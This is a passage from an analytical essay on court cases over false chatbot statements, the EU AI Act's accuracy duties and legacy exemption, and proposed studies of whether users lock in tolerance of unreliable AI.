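- **No actual malice.** Under American law, a public figure must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to prevent errors and warn users, and Walters did not call anyone to dispute this.
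- **No damages.** Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss. He had also never asked OpenAI for a retraction, which he needed to do before claiming punitive damages.

Walters would therefore have lost even if ChatGPT had carried no warnings, but the warnings did help OpenAI. The judge wrote that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl (MLex, *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed*, 2025). Goldman points out that if disclaimers alone were enough, nobody could win this kind of case.

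The ruling doesn't go that far, because Riehl had unusually good reasons to doubt what ChatGPT told him. Suppose a radio station had asked ChatGPT about Walters, believed the answer and cancelled his programme. The station would have read the same disclaimers, but Walters would have suffered a real loss because a reader believed the accusation.

The argument that no reasonable reader would believe a chatbot should also get weaker as chatbots improve, because someone who has found 500 answers in a row to be correct has more reason to believe the next one than someone who catches the chatbot inventing things every week. A court that considers what readers actually believe will then give less weight to the warning. If courts consider only whether there was a warning, they will keep protecting the company however rare errors become, and a sensible response to the chatbots of 2023 would become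 a lasting exemption from liability.

The standard for negligence can also change, at least in principle. Goldman observes that OpenAI is large enough to more or less set the industry's practice, so it will probably always meet a standard based on that practice. Learned Hand's tugboat decision answers this by recognizing that a whole industry can be careless. But a claimant has to prove that carelessness, which Walters did not try to do. A better-prepared claimant could show, for instance, that a cheap automatic search would have caught the false accusation before Riehl saw it.

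### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and it answered that customers could apply for them within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. Moffatt relied on this answer and bought two full-price tickets. The answer linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused a refund.

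In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia's online small-claims tribunal, found that Air Canada had been negligent. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

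Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, and C$812.02 including interest and fees. (He made two slips of C$10 in adding up the fares, both in the airline's favour, so Moffatt should have received C$670.88 in damages.)

This decision rejects the norm that "the user must check the output", at least for a customer asking a company about its own prices. Its reach is limited, partly because small-claims decisions don't bind other courts. Air Canada also never explained how its chatbot worked, so the system may have been following a script rather than generating text. The airline claimed that its terms and conditions protected it but did not give the tribunal a copy, so Rivers did not decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked, as Timberline's did in the dispute over the hospital bid.

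### German orders against xAI and Google

On 6 August 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok replied to a German user on the social network X with a list of organisations that supposedly depended on government money. The list included the campaign group Campact, which denies receiving any. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that Campact obtained a temporary injunction against xAI.

The Hamburg regional court (LG Hamburg (2025)) held that it did not matter that an AI system had written the post. Grok's posts described its statements as based on facts, so users would give them particular weight. xAI had adopted the posts as its own by presenting them on its account. Because the claim was damaging, German law required xAI to prove it, and the company offered no evidence. The court's reasons are short, and it decided without a hearing.

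In May 2026, a Munich court gave the duty to check much fuller consideration. Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, had described a publisher as known for dubious business practices and linked it to unrelated companies. The summary appeared when someone searched for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. None of the web pages Google cited linked the publisher to those companies, and the first one listed didn't mention the publisher.

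Google's lawyers argued that people know they can't trust AI summaries blindly and can follow the links to check them. The court (LG München I (2026)) answered that readers' ability to disprove a statement by further research doesn't normally excuse whoever made it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, because many people read only the headline. The summary made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it. The judges also found Google's position contradictory, since an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

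Google also relied on the protection that German courts give search engines, which don't have to check every page they list. The Munich judges replied that people need search results to use the internet, but can manage without AI summaries. Google could also compare a summary with its sources, which it hadn't done even after the publisher complained. Google said liability could make AI in search impossible, but gave no evidence. By then its system was producing a different summary, with a warning against confusing the publisher with the other companies.

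| Case | Did readers believe the false statement? | Did the possibility of checking help the company? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters, Georgia, 2025 | No | Yes | OpenAI won |
| Moffatt, British Columbia, 2024 | Yes, and bought two tickets | No | Air Canada paid C$812.02 |
| Campact, Hamburg, 2025 | The court expected them to | The court did not discuss it | xAI may not repeat the claim |
| AI Overviews, Munich, 2026 | The court expected them to | No | Google may not repeat most of the claims |

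The Munich ruling leans clearly towards holding companies responsible, but it is one court's interim decision, and it conflicts with the Georgia ruling less directly than the results suggest. Walters sought damages and had to prove fault, whereas the German claimants sought orders to stop the statements, which German law grants whether or not the company was careless. Google and xAI face fines of up to €250,000 for each further violation but owed the claimants no compensation for the original error, so the orders give companies a reason to correct errors after a complaint but much less reason to prevent them.

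Settlements are even harder to interpret. In August 2025 Meta settled with Robby Starbuck, an activist whom its chatbot had falsely linked to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and took him on as an adviser on political bias in AI. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because it dislikes the publicity, and no court rules on the warnings.

### The vendor's absence from cases about invented citations

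Courts have mostly dealt with invented citations by sanctioning the person who filed them. National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026) argues that courts are overlooking the companies that make the chatbots. It counts at least 249 invented citations in 138 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and 13 April 2026. In 113 of those decisions (82%), the person who filed them had no lawyer. Many such people can't afford legal help, lack the experience to doubt a list of cases presented without hedging, and get only a line of small print from the vendor.

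According to the article, sanctions and disclosure rules haven't slowed the problem. There were seven decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 in the first 103 days of 2026, a rate of about 180 a year. These figures include only the errors judges notice, and judges have become more alert. Still, telling people to check is a poor remedy if so many of them can't.

The case for involving vendors is that they can fix the problem for everyone at once. The Princeton test of GPT-5 suggests that a chatbot could look up each case before citing it, which would help a tenant who has never heard of a legal database. But according to the article, the databases often block AI tools, so vendors can't fully solve the problem alone.

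The vendor's absence from these cases is weak evidence that judges tolerate fabrication. A judge deciding a tenancy dispute can sanction the people in the courtroom, but usually can't question a software company that neither side has sued. The opponent who paid lawyers to look for the invented cases may be best placed to sue, having never agreed to the chatbot's terms, but the legal bill will seldom be large enough to justify a lawsuit against OpenAI. A legislature or regulator could act without waiting for someone to sue.

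If a vendor had to pay whenever a user filed a false citation, it might stop its chatbot from answering legal questions, and people without lawyers would lose the useful answers too. Requiring vendors only to check that cited cases exist would avoid most of this loss.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used to screen job applicants, score credit and mark exams (Annex III), and AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts (Annex I). Article 15 requires these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*).

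Robustness here means that a system keeps working despite faults, unexpected inputs or other disruptions. A provider can achieve it with a backup system, for example. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must limit the risk that biased outputs distort what it learns next. Providers must also protect systems against attacks, including attempts to corrupt training data.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical thresholds for accuracy. It leaves the choice of accuracy measure largely to the provider, who must declare the measure and the system's score in the instructions for use. It also directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines how the Act's legal terms relate to machine-learning research, to help the people who will write the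 standards and benchmarks.

The choice of measure matters a great deal. Suppose 100 of 1,000 job applicants are qualified. A program that rejects everybody is right about 900 people, so it is 90% accurate. Another program finds 80 of the qualified applicants but also passes 120 unqualified ones, so it is 86% accurate. An employer who compared only the declared accuracy would buy the first program, even though it finds no qualified applicants. A regulator could object that its accuracy is not "appropriate", but would have to explain why.

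There are good reasons not to set a maximum error rate in the statute. No single rate could suit both AI used in lifts and AI used in exams. A figure based on the models of 2024 would have become too lenient within a couple of years, and vendors who met it would have had little legal reason to improve. The Act instead requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so the standard can rise as systems improve. This guards against lock-in, provided that somebody keeps the technical standards up to date and the system is required to meet them.

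### The exemption for older systems

Many high-risk systems won't have to meet them because Article 111 exempts those already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly. Recital 177, part of the Act's official explanation, justifies this by the need for legal certainty, time to adapt, and continuity for people already using AI systems. Without the exemption, a hospital might have to stop using a useful program while its maker finished the compliance paperwork.

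The cut-off for both kinds of high-risk system was originally 2 August 2026 (text on SpringLex). The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, tied the cut-off to the rules' new starting dates (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

| | Uses such as hiring (Annex III) | AI in regulated products (Annex I) |
|---|---|---|
| Duties were to start | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
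| Duties now start | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Old cut-off for the exemption | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| New cut-off for the exemption | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Extra time to launch an exempt system | 16 months | 24 months |

For AI in regulated products, the duties now start one year later than originally planned, but the exemption's cut-off date is two years later. A medical AI system first sold in January 2027 would originally have had to comply from August 2027. Now it is exempt unless its maker changes the design significantly.

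The exemption also covers copies that don't exist yet. According to the amended law's preamble, a provider that has lawfully sold a single unit can keep selling the same type and model without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. If a company releases a program for screening job applicants on 1 March 2027, it can still sell new copies to private employers in 2035 without meeting Article 15. Under the original dates, the program would have had to comply from its first day. A rival that releases an equally accurate program on 3 December 2027 has to comply immediately. Under a similar rule in the 1960s, American carmakers could have kept building old models without the new safety features as long as they didn't change the design.

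The number of extra exempt systems depends on how many systems companies release and how often they redesign them. If companies released 30 new hiring tools a month, the additional 16 months would add 480 exempt tools. If a quarter of the remaining tools left the market or lost their exemption each year, about 150 of the 480 would still be exempt after four years. AI companies change their products often, so the actual rate could be much higher. It depends heavily on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. According to *Recital 177*, "significant change" means much the same as "substantial modification", which the Act uses elsewhere, but whether a new model qualifies is still open to argument.

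The exemption can discourage improvement. Suppose that complying with the Act costs €200,000 and that a redesign would reduce a tool's errors and earn its maker an extra €150,000. A new company has to comply whichever design it chooses, so it picks the more reliable one. The maker of an exempt tool would have to start complying if it redesigned the tool, and would lose €50,000 overall, so it keeps the old design. The product with more errors then stays on sale only because it reached the market earlier. This would be lock-in in the sense used here, and the exemption would have created the switching cost. Competition could still end it if enough employers bought the better tool.

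Lawmakers have set end dates for other exemptions. Providers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they never change the design, and the Omnibus kept that date. The Omnibus also gave providers of existing image and text generators four months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking their output as AI-generated. A similar end date for private employers' hiring tools would have avoided disruption without letting the exemption last indefinitely.

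### Why the EU delayed its rules

The official reasons for the delay are mostly administrative. European product laws depend on technical standards, because a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without one, each company has to decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means and hope the authorities agree. According to the Omnibus's preamble, these standards, other guidance and the national authorities were all running late, which threatened to raise costs sharply.

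The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025 as part of a larger package. Lawmakers then split off the AI amendments and rushed them through to beat the August deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They met it with six days to spare. The Commission had first wanted the starting dates to depend on when the standards were ready, up to a latest possible date. In comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), Ireland argued for fixed dates to give companies certainty, and the final law has them. Companies can now plan, but if the standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same choice in 2027.

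In November 2025, before the proposal was official, more than 120 civil society groups called the wider package, which also covered privacy law, the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. On AI, critics argue that people assessed by these systems will wait longer for protection because companies and public bodies failed to prepare in time. A company that spent money to comply by August 2026 also gained no advantage over a rival that waited.

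Enforcing Article 15 without a way to measure accuracy would have produced a lot of paperwork and perhaps little reliability, so the missing standards justify starting the duties later. But they don't explain the wider exemption, which will still protect old designs after the standards exist.

The Omnibus also relaxed the duty of organisations that provide or use AI to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood it well enough. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but needn't guarantee any particular level. The preamble cites the burden on smaller firms as a reason. The change is in tension with the norm that people should check AI output, since staff who don't understand a system will be worse at spotting its mistakes.

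### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Even after the duties start, the AI Act won't give someone harmed by an inaccurate system a right to compensation. The Munich court noted that the Act only lets them complain to the supervising authority, in addition to any remedies under other laws.

The AI Liability Directive would have made those other remedies easier to use. The Commission proposed it in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In certain circumstances, they could also have presumed that a company's breach of its duties caused the system's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise. Both powers would have helped a rejected job applicant, who can't see how the employer's program works.

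In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, objected that this would benefit large technology companies. Others had questioned the need for it once the EU had revised its Product Liability Directive. But the revised directive wouldn't help the applicant, whose loss is purely financial. Claims like the applicant's remain under national law, which differs between countries and often requires the victim to prove what went wrong inside the system.

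The proposal had never become law, so its withdrawal left victims no worse off. The withdrawal may still affect reliability, because companies have less reason to prevent errors that nobody can prove.

### Adaptation to flaws or slow lawmaking?

Slow lawmaking explains the new dates better than growing tolerance for unreliable AI does. If legislators had become more tolerant, they would probably have weakened the legal requirements for new systems, but they left Article 15's accuracy requirement intact. The reasons they gave for the delay were unfinished standards and missing authorities, not a belief that errors are acceptable.

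The same amending law also shows that legislators can become stricter quickly. It bans AI systems that make fake sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the package, and existing systems get no exemption. It covers a general-purpose image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. According to the preamble, safeguards should match the state of the art. A provider therefore can't defend itself by arguing that everyone knows its system sometimes produces such images. The harm was obvious and few people defended it, unlike the harm from a hiring program that wrongly rejects one applicant in twenty.

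The legacy exemption is different because it can outlast the reasons for it. Legislators probably wrote it to avoid disruption, not to excuse errors, but if a company keeps an old design to avoid the law, job applicants are affected the same way whatever the legislators intended. Whether this matters in practice will depend on how many companies freeze their designs, which won't be clear until after December 2027.

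Among the court decisions, *Walters* comes closest to making known unreliability a defence, but the reader in that case already knew not to believe the output and the claimant had lost nothing. Courts that expected people to believe the AI ruled against the company. An American case in which someone believed a chatbot's false accusation and acted on it would be a much better test of how far a warning protects the vendor.

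## Studies that could distinguish lock-in from reasonable acceptance

The Munich judges expected readers to believe an AI summary without checking it. If more people do so now than in 2023, they may have got used to errors or noticed that errors are rarer. Either would reduce checking, so a study can't tell them apart by counting checks.

Suppose checking an answer takes £1 worth of someone's time and a missed error costs £40 (invented numbers). When a model gets 5% of answers wrong, a check saves £2 on average and is worth making. When the error rate falls to 1%, a check saves only 40p, and a sensible user stops checking. A careless colleague who had already stopped at 5% now behaves the same way.

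Research on older kinds of automation has the same problem. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models in which people choose what information to look at based on its expected value and the effort needed to get it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites studies in which people were more likely to monitor a system too little when it was highly reliable.

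People use AI differently as its quality changes, and new users arrive who never used the older models. To isolate the effect of past experience, researchers have to give people with different histories of AI use the same system, tasks and stakes.

### Comparing early users with newcomers

Researchers could recruit people who learned to use AI with 2023 models and people who started in 2026, and have both groups use the same current model. They would plant errors so that they know the error rate, and tell both groups what it is.

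In a hypothetical study, participants review summaries, 5% of which contain an error. They can pay 20p to have a summary checked, which always reveals any error, and they lose £6 for each error they miss. An unchecked summary costs them 30p on average, so checking is worthwhile every time and reasonable acceptance can't explain skipping it. Early users may skip checks because they are less careful in general, so everyone also reviews human-written summaries with the same error rate and prices.

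| Share of summaries checked (invented) | Early users | Newcomers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 30% | 45% | −15 points |
| Written by people | 50% | 55% | −5 points |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −10 points |

Early users check AI summaries at a rate 15 percentage points lower than later users do. They also check human summaries at a rate 5 points lower, and their history with AI probably didn't cause that gap. Subtracting it leaves 10 points that might come from having learned on worse models.

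If early users check the model's work less than newcomers do, that supports lock-in only if the gap lasts. If the researchers repeat the test after both groups have used the current model for six months, a gap of 9 points would be evidence of lock-in, while a gap of 1 point would mean early users had been slow to adjust. If early users check as much as newcomers or more in the first test, that would count against lock-in.

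The main source of bias is that early adopters differ from late ones. The subtraction removes differences in general carelessness but not in enthusiasm for AI. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, asked 240 people to estimate an AI system's accuracy before they saw it attempt a task. Each extra point on a five-point scale of trust in automation was associated with an estimate 8.4 percentage points higher. If the early users in the example scored one point higher on that scale, and each percentage point of expected accuracy reduced checking by one percentage point, their greater trust would account for 8.4 points of the 10-point gap. Telling participants the true error rate would reduce this bias only to the extent that they believed it.

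This bias could be large. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that differences between individuals explained much of the variation in how people relied on a chatbot. The best remedy is to study people who didn't choose when to start using AI, such as the staff of a firm that had enough licences for only one of its two branches in 2023 and equipped the other in 2026.

### Assigning early experience at random

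Randomly assigning people to their first model avoids the problem that those who choose to start early may differ from those who start later. One group could work for a month with a model that gets 20% of answers wrong, and the other with one that gets 2% wrong. Everyone then moves to the 2% model, and several weeks later the researchers count how many planted errors each group catches. Early experience has locked in some tolerance if the people who started with the worse model still let more errors through, but not if the two groups now perform alike.

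Existing experiments suggest a third outcome, in which early errors make people stricter. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed people 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods, with labels from a simulated classifier that got 19 right. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and others all the wrong ones. Among people who had studied entomology, those who saw the errors first trusted the classifier less, and their trust stayed low as it improved. One noticed the improvement but had found the early mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive. Of the 27 experts in this group, eight reported that their trust rose and five said it fell.

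Novices overestimated the classifier's accuracy in either order, probably because they couldn't recognise its mistakes. So people may have to miss the errors or not mind them for tolerance to form early. That fits the office whose harmless memos contained mistakes better than a lawyer facing a judge.

The insect study took about 20 minutes and measured trust, not checking. It also ended with a run of errors for one group and a run of correct labels for the other, whereas a test of lock-in needs both groups to finish on the same system.

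Beliefs also carry over from one task to another. Biswas and colleagues had each participant use a simulated AI assistant for three tasks in random order. It was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Someone who left one task believing the assistant to be 80% accurate would start the next about 12 points more optimistic than someone who left believing it to be 40% accurate, so around two thirds of the difference in belief would disappear when the task changed. A system's performance on one task is surely some evidence about its performance on another, though Biswas and colleagues treat the carryover as a departure from rationality. Within a task, beliefs looked more slow to adjust than locked in, because people revised them in the right direction at about half the rate prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from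 evidence.

Bad impressions of one AI system can spread to others. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found across 13 experiments with 3,724 people that participants generalised from one AI system's failure to another system more than they generalised from one person's failure to another person. Participants also saw AI systems as more alike than people. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) studied a similar spillover, in which people who see one algorithm perform badly avoid unrelated ones. A vendor with a reliable product may therefore be distrusted because of its rivals' failures, which could delay the adoption of better systems even if nobody has become more tolerant of errors.

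However, experiencing a failure can make people warier of only the function that failed. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a simulated plant with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Those who experienced missed alarms in training became less complacent about alarms than those who had only heard that failures might happen, but no less complacent about the aid's diagnoses. Researchers should therefore test several kinds of error, including some that participants didn't encounter early on.

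Retesting people weeks later is practical. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) randomly assigned 552 American adults to different ways of practising fact-checking, two of them with AI help, and 474 returned after a median of eight days to judge new claims without AI. People who had seen the evidence before the AI's answer had no clear advantage. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks, during which their unaided ability to tell true claims from false ones declined. Both studies measured skill, but people who are good at finding errors may still not look for them.

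A study also needs to test for over-reliance at the start. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. They rated it as increasingly competent and useful, but their ratings of how appropriate its replies were didn't change. They took a test of over-reliance only after the last session, so the results can't show whether five days of use had made them less critical.

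The hardest part would be finding a firm willing to give half its staff a bad tool for long enough that they build their work around it. A vendor could avoid this problem by releasing an improved model three months early to a random half of its business customers. No customer would receive anything worse than the current product, and the groups would differ only in how long they had used the old one.

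### Firms before and after a new duty

Researchers can test whether a firm's contracts and staffing keep it tolerating unreliable AI by comparing firms before and after a new rule or default takes effect. Suppose a law requires employers to check a sample of their hiring software's decisions. Before the law takes effect, researchers group the employers by how much their work depends on one vendor. They then track how much each group checks and how many errors get through.

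In an invented example, firms with shallow integration and firms with deep integration both check 10% of decisions before the law starts. A year after it starts, the shallowly integrated firms check 40% and the deeply integrated firms check 20%, so the difference-in-differences is 20 points. If the gap remains after the firms' contracts have expired and a more reliable product is on sale, that supports lock-in. If the deeply integrated firms catch up, they were only slow to adjust. If both groups respond equally from the start, integration wasn't the obstacle.

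Burnat and Davidson derive four testable predictions from their model of a vendor and a customer who can't easily leave:

- Firms that have integrated a system more deeply, and have fewer alternatives, monitor it less, and the vendor does less to prevent harm.
- As switching becomes more expensive, the vendor's paperwork stays at the required minimum while harm increases.
- When regulators or other outsiders gain independent access, the gap between the performance a vendor reports and the performance outsiders measure gets smaller.
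- Making it easier to switch helps most in sectors where firms lose a lot from errors and already know how to monitor. Elsewhere, audit rights matter more.

They suggest measuring lock-in by things like the amount of software written for one provider's model, the cost of retraining, and how often firms switch. For monitoring, they suggest the frequency of evaluations and spending on outside audits. They also warn that a sector's underlying risk and its regulators' capacity could distort any comparison. For example, a hospital may both integrate its software deeply and check it carefully because of the kind of work it does. If a study compares two groups before and after a law, their levels of checking should at least have followed parallel trends before it.

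The EU's accuracy duties for hiring software, now due in December 2027, would let researchers compare products released before and after the cut-off. But vendors can make a product exempt by releasing it earlier, so the comparison would partly be between vendors who wanted to avoid the duties and those who didn't. A rush of releases in November 2027 would show how much vendors value the exemption.

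A change of default can provide a cleaner comparison. Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code on 14 August 2026, but let developers keep settings they had already chosen. People who signed up in the two weeks before the change probably resemble those who signed up in the two weeks after. If many more of the earlier group still had all review switched off a year later, the old default would have had a lasting effect.

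### Pricing the move to a more reliable system

Researchers can also measure switching costs directly by offering people a more reliable system that is slower or more expensive and randomly varying its price. They have to make the offer to newcomers as well as existing users. In the invented example where each error costs £50, a new office would pay up to £27,000 over three years for the more accurate tool, while the existing office would need to be paid £13,000 to switch to it. The £40,000 difference is the cost of replacing the old workflow. If newcomers and existing users valued the better tool equally, lock-in couldn't explain why the existing users hadn't bought it.

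The closest model is an experiment on search engines. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 desktop users, nearly all of whom used Google, and tested several reasons why they didn't use Bing.

- **Asking them to choose.** When researchers asked Google users to pick a search engine and helped them set it up, only 1.2% moved to Bing.
- **Paying them to try it.** For $10, 58% of Google users switched for two weeks. A third of those who switched then chose to stay without further payment, mostly saying that Bing was better than they had expected.
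- **Changing the default.** Most users accepted $10 to make Bing their default for two days. Two months later, 46% of them were still using it. Among the users who stayed, 38% said they preferred Bing, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to.

Allcott and colleagues estimated that switching costs were negligible, but that about a third of users were persistently inattentive to the choice. Someone who has kept the same product for years may therefore face negligible switching costs.

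The researchers also made Bing worse for some of the people paid to use it, by reversing the order of the results on each page. These users rated Bing's quality lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That fall could have been chance, but the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points. As in the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people noticed poor quality much more than they acted on it.

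A similar experiment with AI tools could randomly offer some firms free help with the new workflow, others a month's trial, and others an audit of their current error rate. If free help leads firms to switch, switching costs were holding them back. If the trial or the audit is enough, they lacked information. Firms that have had all three and still prefer the old tool are probably right to accept its errors, as long as they bear the consequences themselves.

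Switching search engines, as in this experiment, is easier than switching tools at a company with years of templates and trained staff. An experiment with companies would need far larger payments, and probably a vendor or government to fund them.

### The records researchers would need

Vendors hold the most useful records. For the cohort comparison, researchers need to know when each person started, which models they have used, and how often they edit, undo or check an answer. Vendors could release this data as totals for groups of users, without releasing anyone's conversations. They would also have to publish error rates measured the same way for every version, and keep old models available so researchers can recreate early users' experience with a real system from 2023.

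Regulators could publish the dates of each high-risk system's market release and every later design change, which would show how many vendors freeze a product to keep its exemption. Reports of serious incidents need a count of how often people used the system, because ten incidents in a thousand uses is a much higher rate than ten in a million. Burnat and Davidson also suggest using procurement contracts and records of firms changing providers, and comparing the incidents companies log internally with those they report.

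Courts would need to release the dates of each filing and decision, whether the litigant had a lawyer, and which AI tool was used, if the court knows. A random sample of filings would let researchers estimate how many false citations Charlotin's database misses.

Some records will exist only if firms create them. An office that stops checking everything could still check a random 5% of its documents. In the invented office, this would cost £2,500 a year and catch about 15 errors with the old tool or about four with the new one. The manager who wants £40,000 for a better workflow could then put a figure in the request.
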